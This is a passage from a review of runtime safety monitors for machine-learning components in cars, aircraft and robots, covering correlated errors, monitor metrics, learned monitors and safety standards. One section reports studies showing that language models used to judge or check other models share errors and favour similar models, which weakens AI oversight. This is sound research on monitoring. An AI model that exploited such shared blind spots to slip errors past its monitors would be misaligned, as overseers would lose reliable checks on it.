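Between stages 2 and 5, training cut the controller's own crashes by 42%, but the car with its monitor became slightly less safe. At stage 2, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per km and failed to prevent 0.12. At stage 5, it prevented about 0.165 and failed to prevent 0.125. Training more than halved the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but did not reduce those it couldn't.

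The difference between 0.120 and 0.125 is small enough to be chance, but the same reversal happened at all four levels of traffic. It was largest with twice as many vehicles, where the stage 5 controller had 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller on its own but 18% more with the monitor.

This matters for the product rule, which multiplies the rate of dangerous situations by the share the monitor misses. If the developers had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across the four levels of traffic. The actual average was 0.174, so they would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

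Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. This takes much more work than testing each part separately, and it removes much of the saving in effort that made a separate monitor attractive. They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. It plausibly would, since the controller would learn to avoid exactly the situations that the monitor can detect.

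Coverage does not have to fall when a controller improves. Between stages 1 and 2, the controller's crashes fell by almost half while coverage stayed at 0.76. The monitor also made the car safer at every stage. However, the simulation let it brake only when the car would otherwise crash, so it could do no harm.

The simulation was crude, and even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that improving a controller can make a monitored car less safe, but say it doesn't show how common such cases are. Even so, anyone making a safety argument can no longer assume that they don't happen.

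### Correlated errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. The 75 to 80% agreement that Ashuach and colleagues found between models doesn't show whether they do, because it includes questions that both models answered correctly. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

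*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for picking a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

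Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. Whatever the cause, a monitor that chooses the same wrong option as the model will approve the error.

Using a model from a different company made little difference. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on HELM, and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers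 knew of no public link between the two.

A second model can still catch many errors. Suppose a model gets 200 questions wrong, and a second model gets 100 of those wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60 of the 100, as the HELM average suggests, a monitor that flags every disagreement catches 140 of the 200 errors. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, it would catch about 167.

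Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

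The team then had nine models judge whether the answers of 39 models were right, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the team adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid bias.

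Goel, Strüber and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second model will become a less independent check just as people find it harder to spot the errors themselves. The study used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how similar current models' mistakes are on long tasks.

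Studies from 2026 mostly have similar findings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together they did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors.

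There is some evidence that a second review adds more when a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between the defects found in two reviews. It was 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and between 37% and 46% when different models did them. However, two reviews can overlap because both found the real defects, so overlap is not a direct measure of shared blind spots.

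Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect on reliability more directly. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The programs' failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept.

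These results seem to contradict the earlier ones in one respect, because the stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker models' did. The choice of models compared may explain the difference. Nogueira and colleagues averaged each model's similarity to all the others, many of them weak, and the weak models tended to make the same simple mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the highest agreement when both models were accurate.

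### Which differences help

A designer can separate a model from its monitor by giving them different developers, methods, training data or sensors. Of these, using different developers has the weakest record. The students made the same mistakes even though they were at separate universities, and changing the provider of a language model has only a small effect. Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this was one reason Boeing decided against separately developed versions of the 777's software.

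Building the monitor with a different method helps if it changes which inputs are hard. Nogueira and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model helped more. Using a new type of judge may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for grading. A larger change is to give the monitor a different task. The certificate check that Jackson and colleagues propose doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, so one in unusual clothing is no harder for it than any other.

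The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Language models share much of their data, and a gap in that data could explain many shared errors, but none of these studies varied only the data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues say that proving what causes the bias in judges would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which is still an open problem. The experiment would be simpler for pedestrian detectors. A team could train two detectors on the same images and a third on different images, then count how often each pair misses the same person.

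Giving the monitor a different sensor has the clearest physical justification, since mud on a camera lens can't block a lidar unit elsewhere on the car. But this protects only against sensor failures. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even with different sensors, design faults in the software that processes their data may still not be independent. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation had its own sensor and used a different method, but it still missed 43% of the final controller's crashes in default traffic.

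None of these studies counted joint failures of a real pedestrian detector and its monitor on the road. For the most critical systems, even a large road trial would not be enough. If a detector and its monitor each failed independently on about one input in 32,000, they would fail together on about one in a billion. Confirming that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion inputs without a joint failure, and avoiding tests of that size was one of the reasons for adding a monitor. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

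## How many errors monitors catch, and what they cost

A monitor that shares some of a model's weaknesses can still be useful if it catches enough errors without rejecting too many correct outputs. Measuring this takes two numbers, because a monitor could catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

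In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures. They score how safe the system is after each output and how well it is doing its job, then average the differences over a set of test inputs:

safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

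availability cost = average of (performance without the monitor − performance with it)

In the simplest version, the system is unsafe only if it accepts a wrong output, and its performance suffers only if the monitor rejects a correct one. Each measure is then a count divided by the number of inputs. Suppose the pedestrian detector processes 1,000 images and gets 70 wrong, and the monitor rejects 56 of the wrong outputs and 93 of the correct ones:

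| Outputs | Number | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 56 | Safety gain: 0.056 |
| Wrong, accepted | 14 | Residual hazard: 0.014 |
| Correct, rejected | 93 | Availability cost: 0.093 |
| Correct, accepted | 837 | n/a |

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, 0.07, so a large safety gain may only mean that the detector makes many errors. The monitor catches 56 of the detector's 70 errors, a coverage of 80%. It raises a false alarm on only 10% of correct outputs, but correct outputs are so common that 62% of all alarms are false.

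Counting errors treats them all as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 km/h limit is worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20. They also tested a monitor in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast falls too low or if detections appear and disappear implausibly. The team ran the scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

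| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when scored by image, with little downside. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the car's availability by 80%. Availability fell so far because the first stop ended the run, so an early alarm lost all the driving that would have followed. For example, a monitor that raised false alarms on 1% of images, independently of each other, would stop 89% of runs of 220 images, the length used here. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so it would probably lose less than 80% of its availability. The simulated car could also stop instantly, which a real car can't, so the real safety gain would be smaller.

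False alarms can also make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues evaluated a monitor that checks possible emergency landing zones for a drone. It rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones, but reduced the danger of the landings by only about a third. If the monitor rejects a safe zone and there is no other, the drone switches off its motors and parachutes down wherever it is.

### Unusual inputs and errors

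Many monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, but a model may be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, examines how many errors such a monitor would catch if it were perfect.

They used two types of neural network and 27 test sets, each mixing ordinary and unusual images. Some unusual images showed objects from classes absent from the network's training data. Others were blurred, pixelated or brightened, or contained small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. The team knew which images were unusual, so it could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those.

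This monitor should do best with unknown classes, because a network is always wrong about classes it wasn't trained on. Even then, its median coverage was below 93%, because it accepted every error on an ordinary image. Coverage was lower for the other kinds of unusual image, and the monitor also rejected many correct outputs. When the team doubled the brightness of one set of images, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejects all the brightened images rejects about four correct outputs for every error it catches.

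The 93% probably overstates how well the monitor would do in use, where unusual inputs are rarer. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images and all images of unknown classes. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect detector of unknown classes catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only one image in 100 shows an unknown class, the same detector catches 100 of the roughly 724 errors in every 10,000 images, or 14%.

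Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently on detecting unusual images than on detecting errors, so a developer who uses the first ranking may choose the wrong monitor.

Dario and colleagues tested all three of the types of monitor they distinguish on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The operational-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits. The unfamiliar-data monitor rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) or number of edges. The error monitor compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Their published scores imply:

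| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar data | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Errors | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of errors as of correct outputs. The first two monitors did little better. All three together caught almost half of the errors, but mainly because they rejected two fifths of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems.

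When images were deliberately and strongly corrupted, the unfamiliar-data monitor caught nearly all the errors in most cases, but it did so by rejecting almost every image. Even with the lightest random noise, when the network was still right on 68% of the images, the monitor rejected practically all of them. By contrast, the error monitor caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The error monitor relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

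The two monitors are therefore useful for different things, and it makes sense to screen out badly corrupted images before looking for errors in the rest. That still leaves a gap, because an image may look valid and produce a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features its answer should rest on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out this problem and proposes a monitor that checks for those features inside the network.

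### Monitors that learn to predict failure

Developers can also train a monitor on the model's own record of successes and failures. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), from the universities of York and Oxford, set out a seven-step process in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, and tried it on a network that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy:

1. Identify what could degrade the input. The team chose haze and blur.
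2. Create degraded data. Five levels of haze and five of blur gave 25 versions of 4,110 images, or 102,750 images in all.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on each version.
4. Give each version a safety level. The car drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, slows down between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person below 40%. Fifteen versions fell into the first level, seven into the second and three into the third.
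5. Divide the images into training and test data.
6. Train a second neural network to predict the safety level from the image.
7. Test the new monitor.

The monitor predicted the right safety level for 92% of images. Always answering "drive normally" would have scored 60%. The images were split randomly into training and test sets, so the monitor had probably been trained on many of the test signs at other levels of haze and blur, which would make its task easier.

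The safety level describes the viewing conditions, not the individual output. If the network misreads a perfectly clear sign, the monitor's correct output is still "drive normally". In this respect, the monitor resembles an uncertainty wrapper that uses a neural network instead of a decision tree. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions are more complex than artificial haze and blur. They also warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

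*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, which assesses each of a classifier's outputs separately and withholds the doubtful ones. The rest of the system can easily detect and respond to a missing output, whereas a wrong output looks like any other. SPROUT calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, whether other classifiers agree with it, and whether the classifier gives similar inputs the same answer. A random forest then uses these measures to decide whether to withhold the output.

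The team trained the random forest on the results of eight classifiers on 29 datasets and tested it on four others, covering network attacks, handwritten digits and fake fingerprints. In the best case, a simple classifier was wrong on 22.63% of a set of network data, and SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its outputs, including all the errors and almost no correct answers. In a weaker case, a decision tree was wrong on 14.8% of another set. SPROUT caught half of the errors, but only 60% of the outputs it withheld were wrong. Withholding the others reduced the share of inputs with a correct answer from 85.2% to 80.2%.

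The random forest relied mostly on the predictions of other classifiers, which accounted for 87% of its decisions by a standard measure of importance. The classifier's own probabilities accounted for only 6%. This favours outside estimates, but some of the monitored classifiers were simple, and a stronger classifier can easily spot their mistakes. An engineer who has a stronger classifier might do better to use it for the task itself.

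### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

The most demanding recent test of monitors, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), compares them with using no monitor. It uses simulated robot arms that follow written instructions, such as where to put an object. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts again, which saves time if the attempt would have failed but otherwise wastes it.

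Alarms are hard to judge in ordinary use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an alarm can be correct even if no failure follows, since the intervention may have prevented the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the simulator's state every few steps and restarting from there to see what would have happened otherwise. They did this 128,340 times, from points along 1,562 original attempts.

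They also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford. In simplified form,

break-even false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × d × saving / cost

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures the monitor catches. The saving is what the robot gains by stopping a doomed attempt early, and the cost is what it loses by stopping a good one. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, the monitor catches every failure, the saving is worth 0.3 resets, and a false alarm costs 1.3. The break-even rate is then 2.6%.

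Given the robots' actual figures, even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 tests using the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but they failed all 15 tests of whether acting on their alarms led to smaller losses than never intervening.

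A monitor that detects failures well can therefore still leave the system worse off. The limit of 2% to 3% doesn't carry over to cars, because a failed attempt in this simulation only wasted time. If each failure in the example also did damage equivalent to five resets, and the monitor could always prevent that damage, the break-even rate would rise to about 32%. The saving would rise to 5.3 resets, while the loss from a false alarm would rise to about 1.9, because the new attempt might also break something. For a system that can kill people, many false alarms may be worth tolerating, as long as the alarms themselves are not dangerous.

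The value of an alarm also depends on what the system can do in response. In one setting, 66 attempts failed. In 14 of them, the robot at some point still had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. If it could also back away and try again, using a fixed manoeuvre, that number rose to 34. In other settings, the manoeuvre reduced the robot's chances.

### Who monitors a learned monitor?

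Engineers add a monitor because they can't verify the model. If the monitor is also learned, they can't verify it either, and its mistakes also come without warning. Adding another learned monitor to check the first would raise the same problem, as would every one after it.

A monitor's task is easier than that of the model it checks only if the monitor may miss some errors, raise some false alarms, or check for something simpler, such as haze. Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors, and predicting one of three safety levels is simpler than reading a sign. But detecting every error without false alarms is no easier than the original task. If a detector only has to report whether a pedestrian is present, a monitor that identified all of the detector's errors, and only those, would also provide the right answer and could replace the detector.

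Another reply is that engineers need to know only how often the monitor is wrong, not when. They can count its mistakes on fresh labelled data and calculate an upper bound on its error rate, as they do for the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper. This stops the regress because counting mistakes doesn't require another monitor. But, as with a wrapper, the bound holds only for conditions similar to those in the data, and only until developers retrain the model.

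Engineers also need to know which kind of mistake the bound covers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines two separate risks: raising a false alarm on a safe output and missing an unsafe one. The risk of false alarms is usually easier to bound, because successes are plentiful. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that predicts the result of the robot's next actions and uses it to estimate the risk of failure. The monitor's alarm thresholds are set using successful runs only, which bounds false alarms but not missed failures. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone was 77% for one robot-control model and 86.5% for another. To bound missed failures as well, a team needs a large sample of failures, which a good model rarely produces.

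A mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a "cautious" monitor as one that never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same observations. But the ideal monitor may itself be wrong, because its observations do not fully reveal the state of the world.

The remaining reply is to use written rules as the last layer. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such monitors, which ends the regress for everything the rules cover. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe one for a Renault factory, where a learned model inspects photographs of welds. The team measured how bright, dark or blurred an image could be before the model's performance dropped, then wrote rules to reject images outside those limits.

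LNE, a French testing and certification body, tested these rules on 11,000 images. They caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded images, depending on the type of defect, and between 21% and 32% of the alarms were false. LNE did not count how many of the model's errors the rules caught. The model can also pass a bad weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph, and a rule about brightness won't catch that error. On the runway images, the rules about the aircraft's position and attitude caught only 23% of the errors. A last layer of rules can guarantee that the system stays within certain limits, but someone still has to measure how often the learned parts are wrong within those limits.

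### What practitioners complain about

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and industry articles and concluded that research on monitors often overlooks the difficulties of the people who have to use them. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about these difficulties. Most came from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications, and two were academic researchers who had worked in industry.

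One interviewee complained that a monitor reduces performance. When every detection needs a "second opinion", the system loses some correct ones. The runway and robot experiments suggest that this loss of availability is a serious problem. The same interviewee said that a car has little computing power to spare, so the monitor has to be very light or run on a separate device. A slow monitor can also make the whole system miss its deadlines.

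Another complaint was that the burden of ensuring safety merely moves from the model to the monitor. Existing safety standards are a poor fit for machine learning, so companies often base their safety case on a monitor that is not learned. The interviewee objected that "it should be the combination of the two that makes up safety". Supporters of a separate monitor intend to move the burden. But if the monitor catches only half of the errors, the system's safety still depends heavily on how often the model makes them.

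A functional safety manager added that keeping the model and the monitor from interfering with each other complicates the design, because designers have to protect the monitor's memory and communications from the model's faults.

Several people also struggled to specify a monitor. They didn't know what confidence score to require or how it related to correct behaviour. Some could not look inside the model, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. Without that access, they could not use any monitor that reads the model's internal states, however accurate it is.

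Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and some of the complaints came from only one person. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow a lighter monitor with fewer false alarms. But engineers would again need evidence about the model itself, which the separate monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

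## What standards and regulators ask for

The National Academies committee wants evidence from the model as well as from separate parts. In its chapter on system engineering, the committee states that each learned component "must quantify its uncertainty". In Finding 3-5, it calls for calibrated estimates so that the system can account for uncertainty when it makes decisions. The committee says that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must resemble what the system will encounter in use.

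The committee also thinks each learned component should have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. A vision system would typically have a third part that checks whether the system is still in its operational domain. A separate team with its own data should verify and validate all of this.

Neither detector will be perfect. A check on the operational domain might use GPS to confirm that a car is on a motorway and a camera to look for fog. If a learned component is used to detect fog, it will sometimes be wrong, and the car may then drive in conditions it was not designed for.

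Novelty detectors that rely on a network's internal states can miss new features, because networks tend to represent only the features that their training required. If no pedestrian in the training images wore reflective strips, the network may be unable to represent them, and the detector may treat a road worker wearing them as an ordinary pedestrian. According to Finding 3-7, developers cannot check before deployment whether their data cover all the differences that matter.

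The committee's report is advisory. Safety standards are more specific about how developers may share a requirement between a model and its monitor.

### Dividing a safety requirement

An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test a part, based on the harm its failure could do. In ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, the levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers determine the level by rating how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where this could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The third rating is worse for ghost braking than for a missed pedestrian, because the driver cannot counteract the braking.

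Clause 5 of Part 9 allows developers to divide a requirement between two independent elements, each at a lower level or with one of them at no safety level at all:

| Original level | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | D + none, C + A, B + B |
| C | C + none, B + A |
| B | B + none, A + A |
| A | A + none |

"None" means ordinary quality management. If it counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in each division add up to the original level. The first division in each row fits the doer and checker design, in which the checker takes on the full level.

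The division is allowed only if each element can meet the original requirement by itself. Developers must also analyse failures that could affect both elements and show that the two are sufficiently independent, so running two copies of the same software is not enough.

Many monitors of learned components would fail the first condition. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, for example, missed too many crashes to meet a collision-avoidance requirement by itself. The second condition is hard to meet because separately built parts often fail on the same inputs. Integrity levels describe how carefully engineers build each part, so a permitted division does not show how often both parts fail together.

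ISO has since published two documents about AI and safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements, describes designs in which a supervision function keeps an AI system within safe limits. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is specific to road vehicles and covers the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment, according to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026). The SAE document covers only verification and validation during development and has no mandatory requirements.

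UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case. The developer has to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, according to the National Academies committee. A developer could in principle rely on a separate monitor, the model's own confidence or both, but would have to justify the choice.

### What EASA asks of a monitor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out more detailed objectives for monitoring. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Five of its objectives concern monitoring:

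- **EXP-04:** the system can indicate how much confidence to place in the learned part's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** the system can monitor whether its inputs are within the limits for which the developer guarantees performance.
- **EXP-06:** the system can monitor whether its outputs are within set performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** the system can monitor whether confidence in the outputs is at the specified level.
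- **EXP-08:** the system's recorded data include the results of the previous three monitoring functions.

These objectives apply to the "AI-based system" and do not specify which part of it should meet them, so either a model's calibrated confidence or an uncertainty wrapper could plausibly satisfy EXP-04. EASA acknowledges that the input check in EXP-05 can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much more complicated for images.

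Two further objectives concern a separate layer of protection. Under SRM-01, the applicant considers how fully it has met the objectives for explaining the model and assuring its training, then decides whether the remaining risk requires such a layer. If it does, the applicant adds one under SRM-02. EASA's main example is a monitor that disables the learned part and switches to a traditional backup.

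This extra layer can compensate for gaps in those two areas, but not for an inadequate safety assessment. EASA therefore treats a separate monitor as a supplement to evidence about the model. A monitor is more likely to be needed if the learned part is involved in critical functions or the system has more autonomy.

### Whether a monitor can lower the model's level

Aviation has its own integrity levels, called development assurance levels. They run from A, the strictest, to E, which is for functions whose failure would not affect safety. A function normally needs level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.

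Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, show how much the severity of a failure can depend on a warning. Their report is a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned flight software. It analyses a system that uses a camera to find other aircraft and alert the pilots:

| Failure | Pilots know? | Severity |
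|---|---|---|
| The system stops working | Yes | Minor |
| The system stops working, with no threat nearby | No | Major |
| The system stops working, with another aircraft posing a threat | No | Hazardous |

The severity is the same if the system gives wrong guidance instead of stopping. So a monitor that reliably reports failures could turn a hazardous failure into a minor one.

Level B normally applies where a failure would be hazardous, but EASA will initially accept learned parts only at level C or below. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside a learned part. As worded, this rule does not prevent developers from dividing a requirement between the learned part and a conventional monitor outside it.

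Cima and colleagues take a stricter view. They discuss ASTM F3269-17, a standard for run-time assurance in drones, under which a complex function may need less assurance if engineers build the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller rigorously. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues argue that the neural network, the software that tracks its detections over time, and the check for unfamiliar inputs should together have a high level of assurance, and that adding such a monitor cannot lower that level.

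Two of their reasons are familiar objections to a separate checker. Stopping can itself be dangerous, and a monitor may have to be as complex as the network to recognise danger. They argue that if so, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the network. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so it cannot ensure that the network works often enough to be useful.

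These reasons apply best to perception. Cima and colleagues accept that run-time assurance can be a valid solution where a simple monitor and a safe recovery are possible, and they discuss Cofer's taxiing aircraft, which can check its position by GPS. They leave open whether future work could find a way to give developers credit for a monitor. Daedalean has a commercial interest in an approval route that relies on evidence about the network, but a simple perception monitor is indeed difficult to build.

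### Rules that are still drafts

EASA's objectives are not yet binding. EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. However, it may refer to the paper when certifying a particular project, so an applicant may have to address the objectives before they become law.

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

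EASA does not seem to have published the second proposal by September 2026. That month, EASA (2026) listed its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The list includes NPA 2025-07 and a draft third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, but not the second proposal. According to EASA, the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to more autonomous systems.

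The industry's own standard is also late. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

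The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Like EASA's initial policy, it goes no higher than level C. A developer therefore cannot use it to justify a neural network at level A for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, however good the network's monitor is.

The United States may not follow the same route. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European policies as complementary but different.

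### Separate data and separate people

A monitor can be a separate part of the running system even if the team that built the model also built the monitor and tested both on the same data. Several of these texts therefore also call for separate data or separate people.

Separately collected test data help reveal shortcuts that a model has learned. The National Academies committee describes a system that relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. If the test images also show bears in snow and dogs on grass, the system will pass. A team that collects its own images is more likely to include a dog in the snow. The committee recommends that the verification team write its own data requirements and that a separate data management team collect the data. Independent teams should specify and collect the test data for the detector that checks the operational domain.

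The development process described by Cima and colleagues includes "independent data and learning verification", a step to check that the data meet the requirements and that developers used them correctly throughout. For example, developers must keep the test data out of training. They may test several models on the same data only under careful control, because picking the model that scores best can invalidate the performance guarantee.

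People who didn't develop a system may notice errors that its developers overlooked. The National Academies committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, and treats good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. That may be too optimistic, since Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working separately.

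The texts differ in how firmly they ask for each kind of separation:

| What is separate | Text | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | ISO 26262 | Required if developers divide an integrity level |
| Parts | EASA's concept paper | Possible requirement for the extra layer of protection, depending on the safety assessment |
| Parts | National Academies | Recommended, as a novelty detector for each learned component |
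| Data | National Academies | Recommended |
| Data | Cima and colleagues | Step in a proposed process |
| People | ISO 26262 | Required for the safety assessment at level D |
| People | EASA's concept paper | Expected for objectives marked "with independence" |
| People | National Academies | Recommended |

"Required" here means that a developer must do it to comply with the standard, which is not the same as a legal duty.

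EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. Organisations that rely on the outputs without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An image-analysis tool that looks for damage to aircraft parts might need no qualification if an inspector independently examines every part, but the tool would then save the inspector little work.

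### When a model's own confidence counts as evidence

EASA accepts a role for self-assessment in safety evidence. Its concept paper notes that a learned application may be able to estimate the uncertainty of its own outputs, and that these estimates may feed monitoring functions that contribute to the safety case. The applicant still has to show that the monitoring works.

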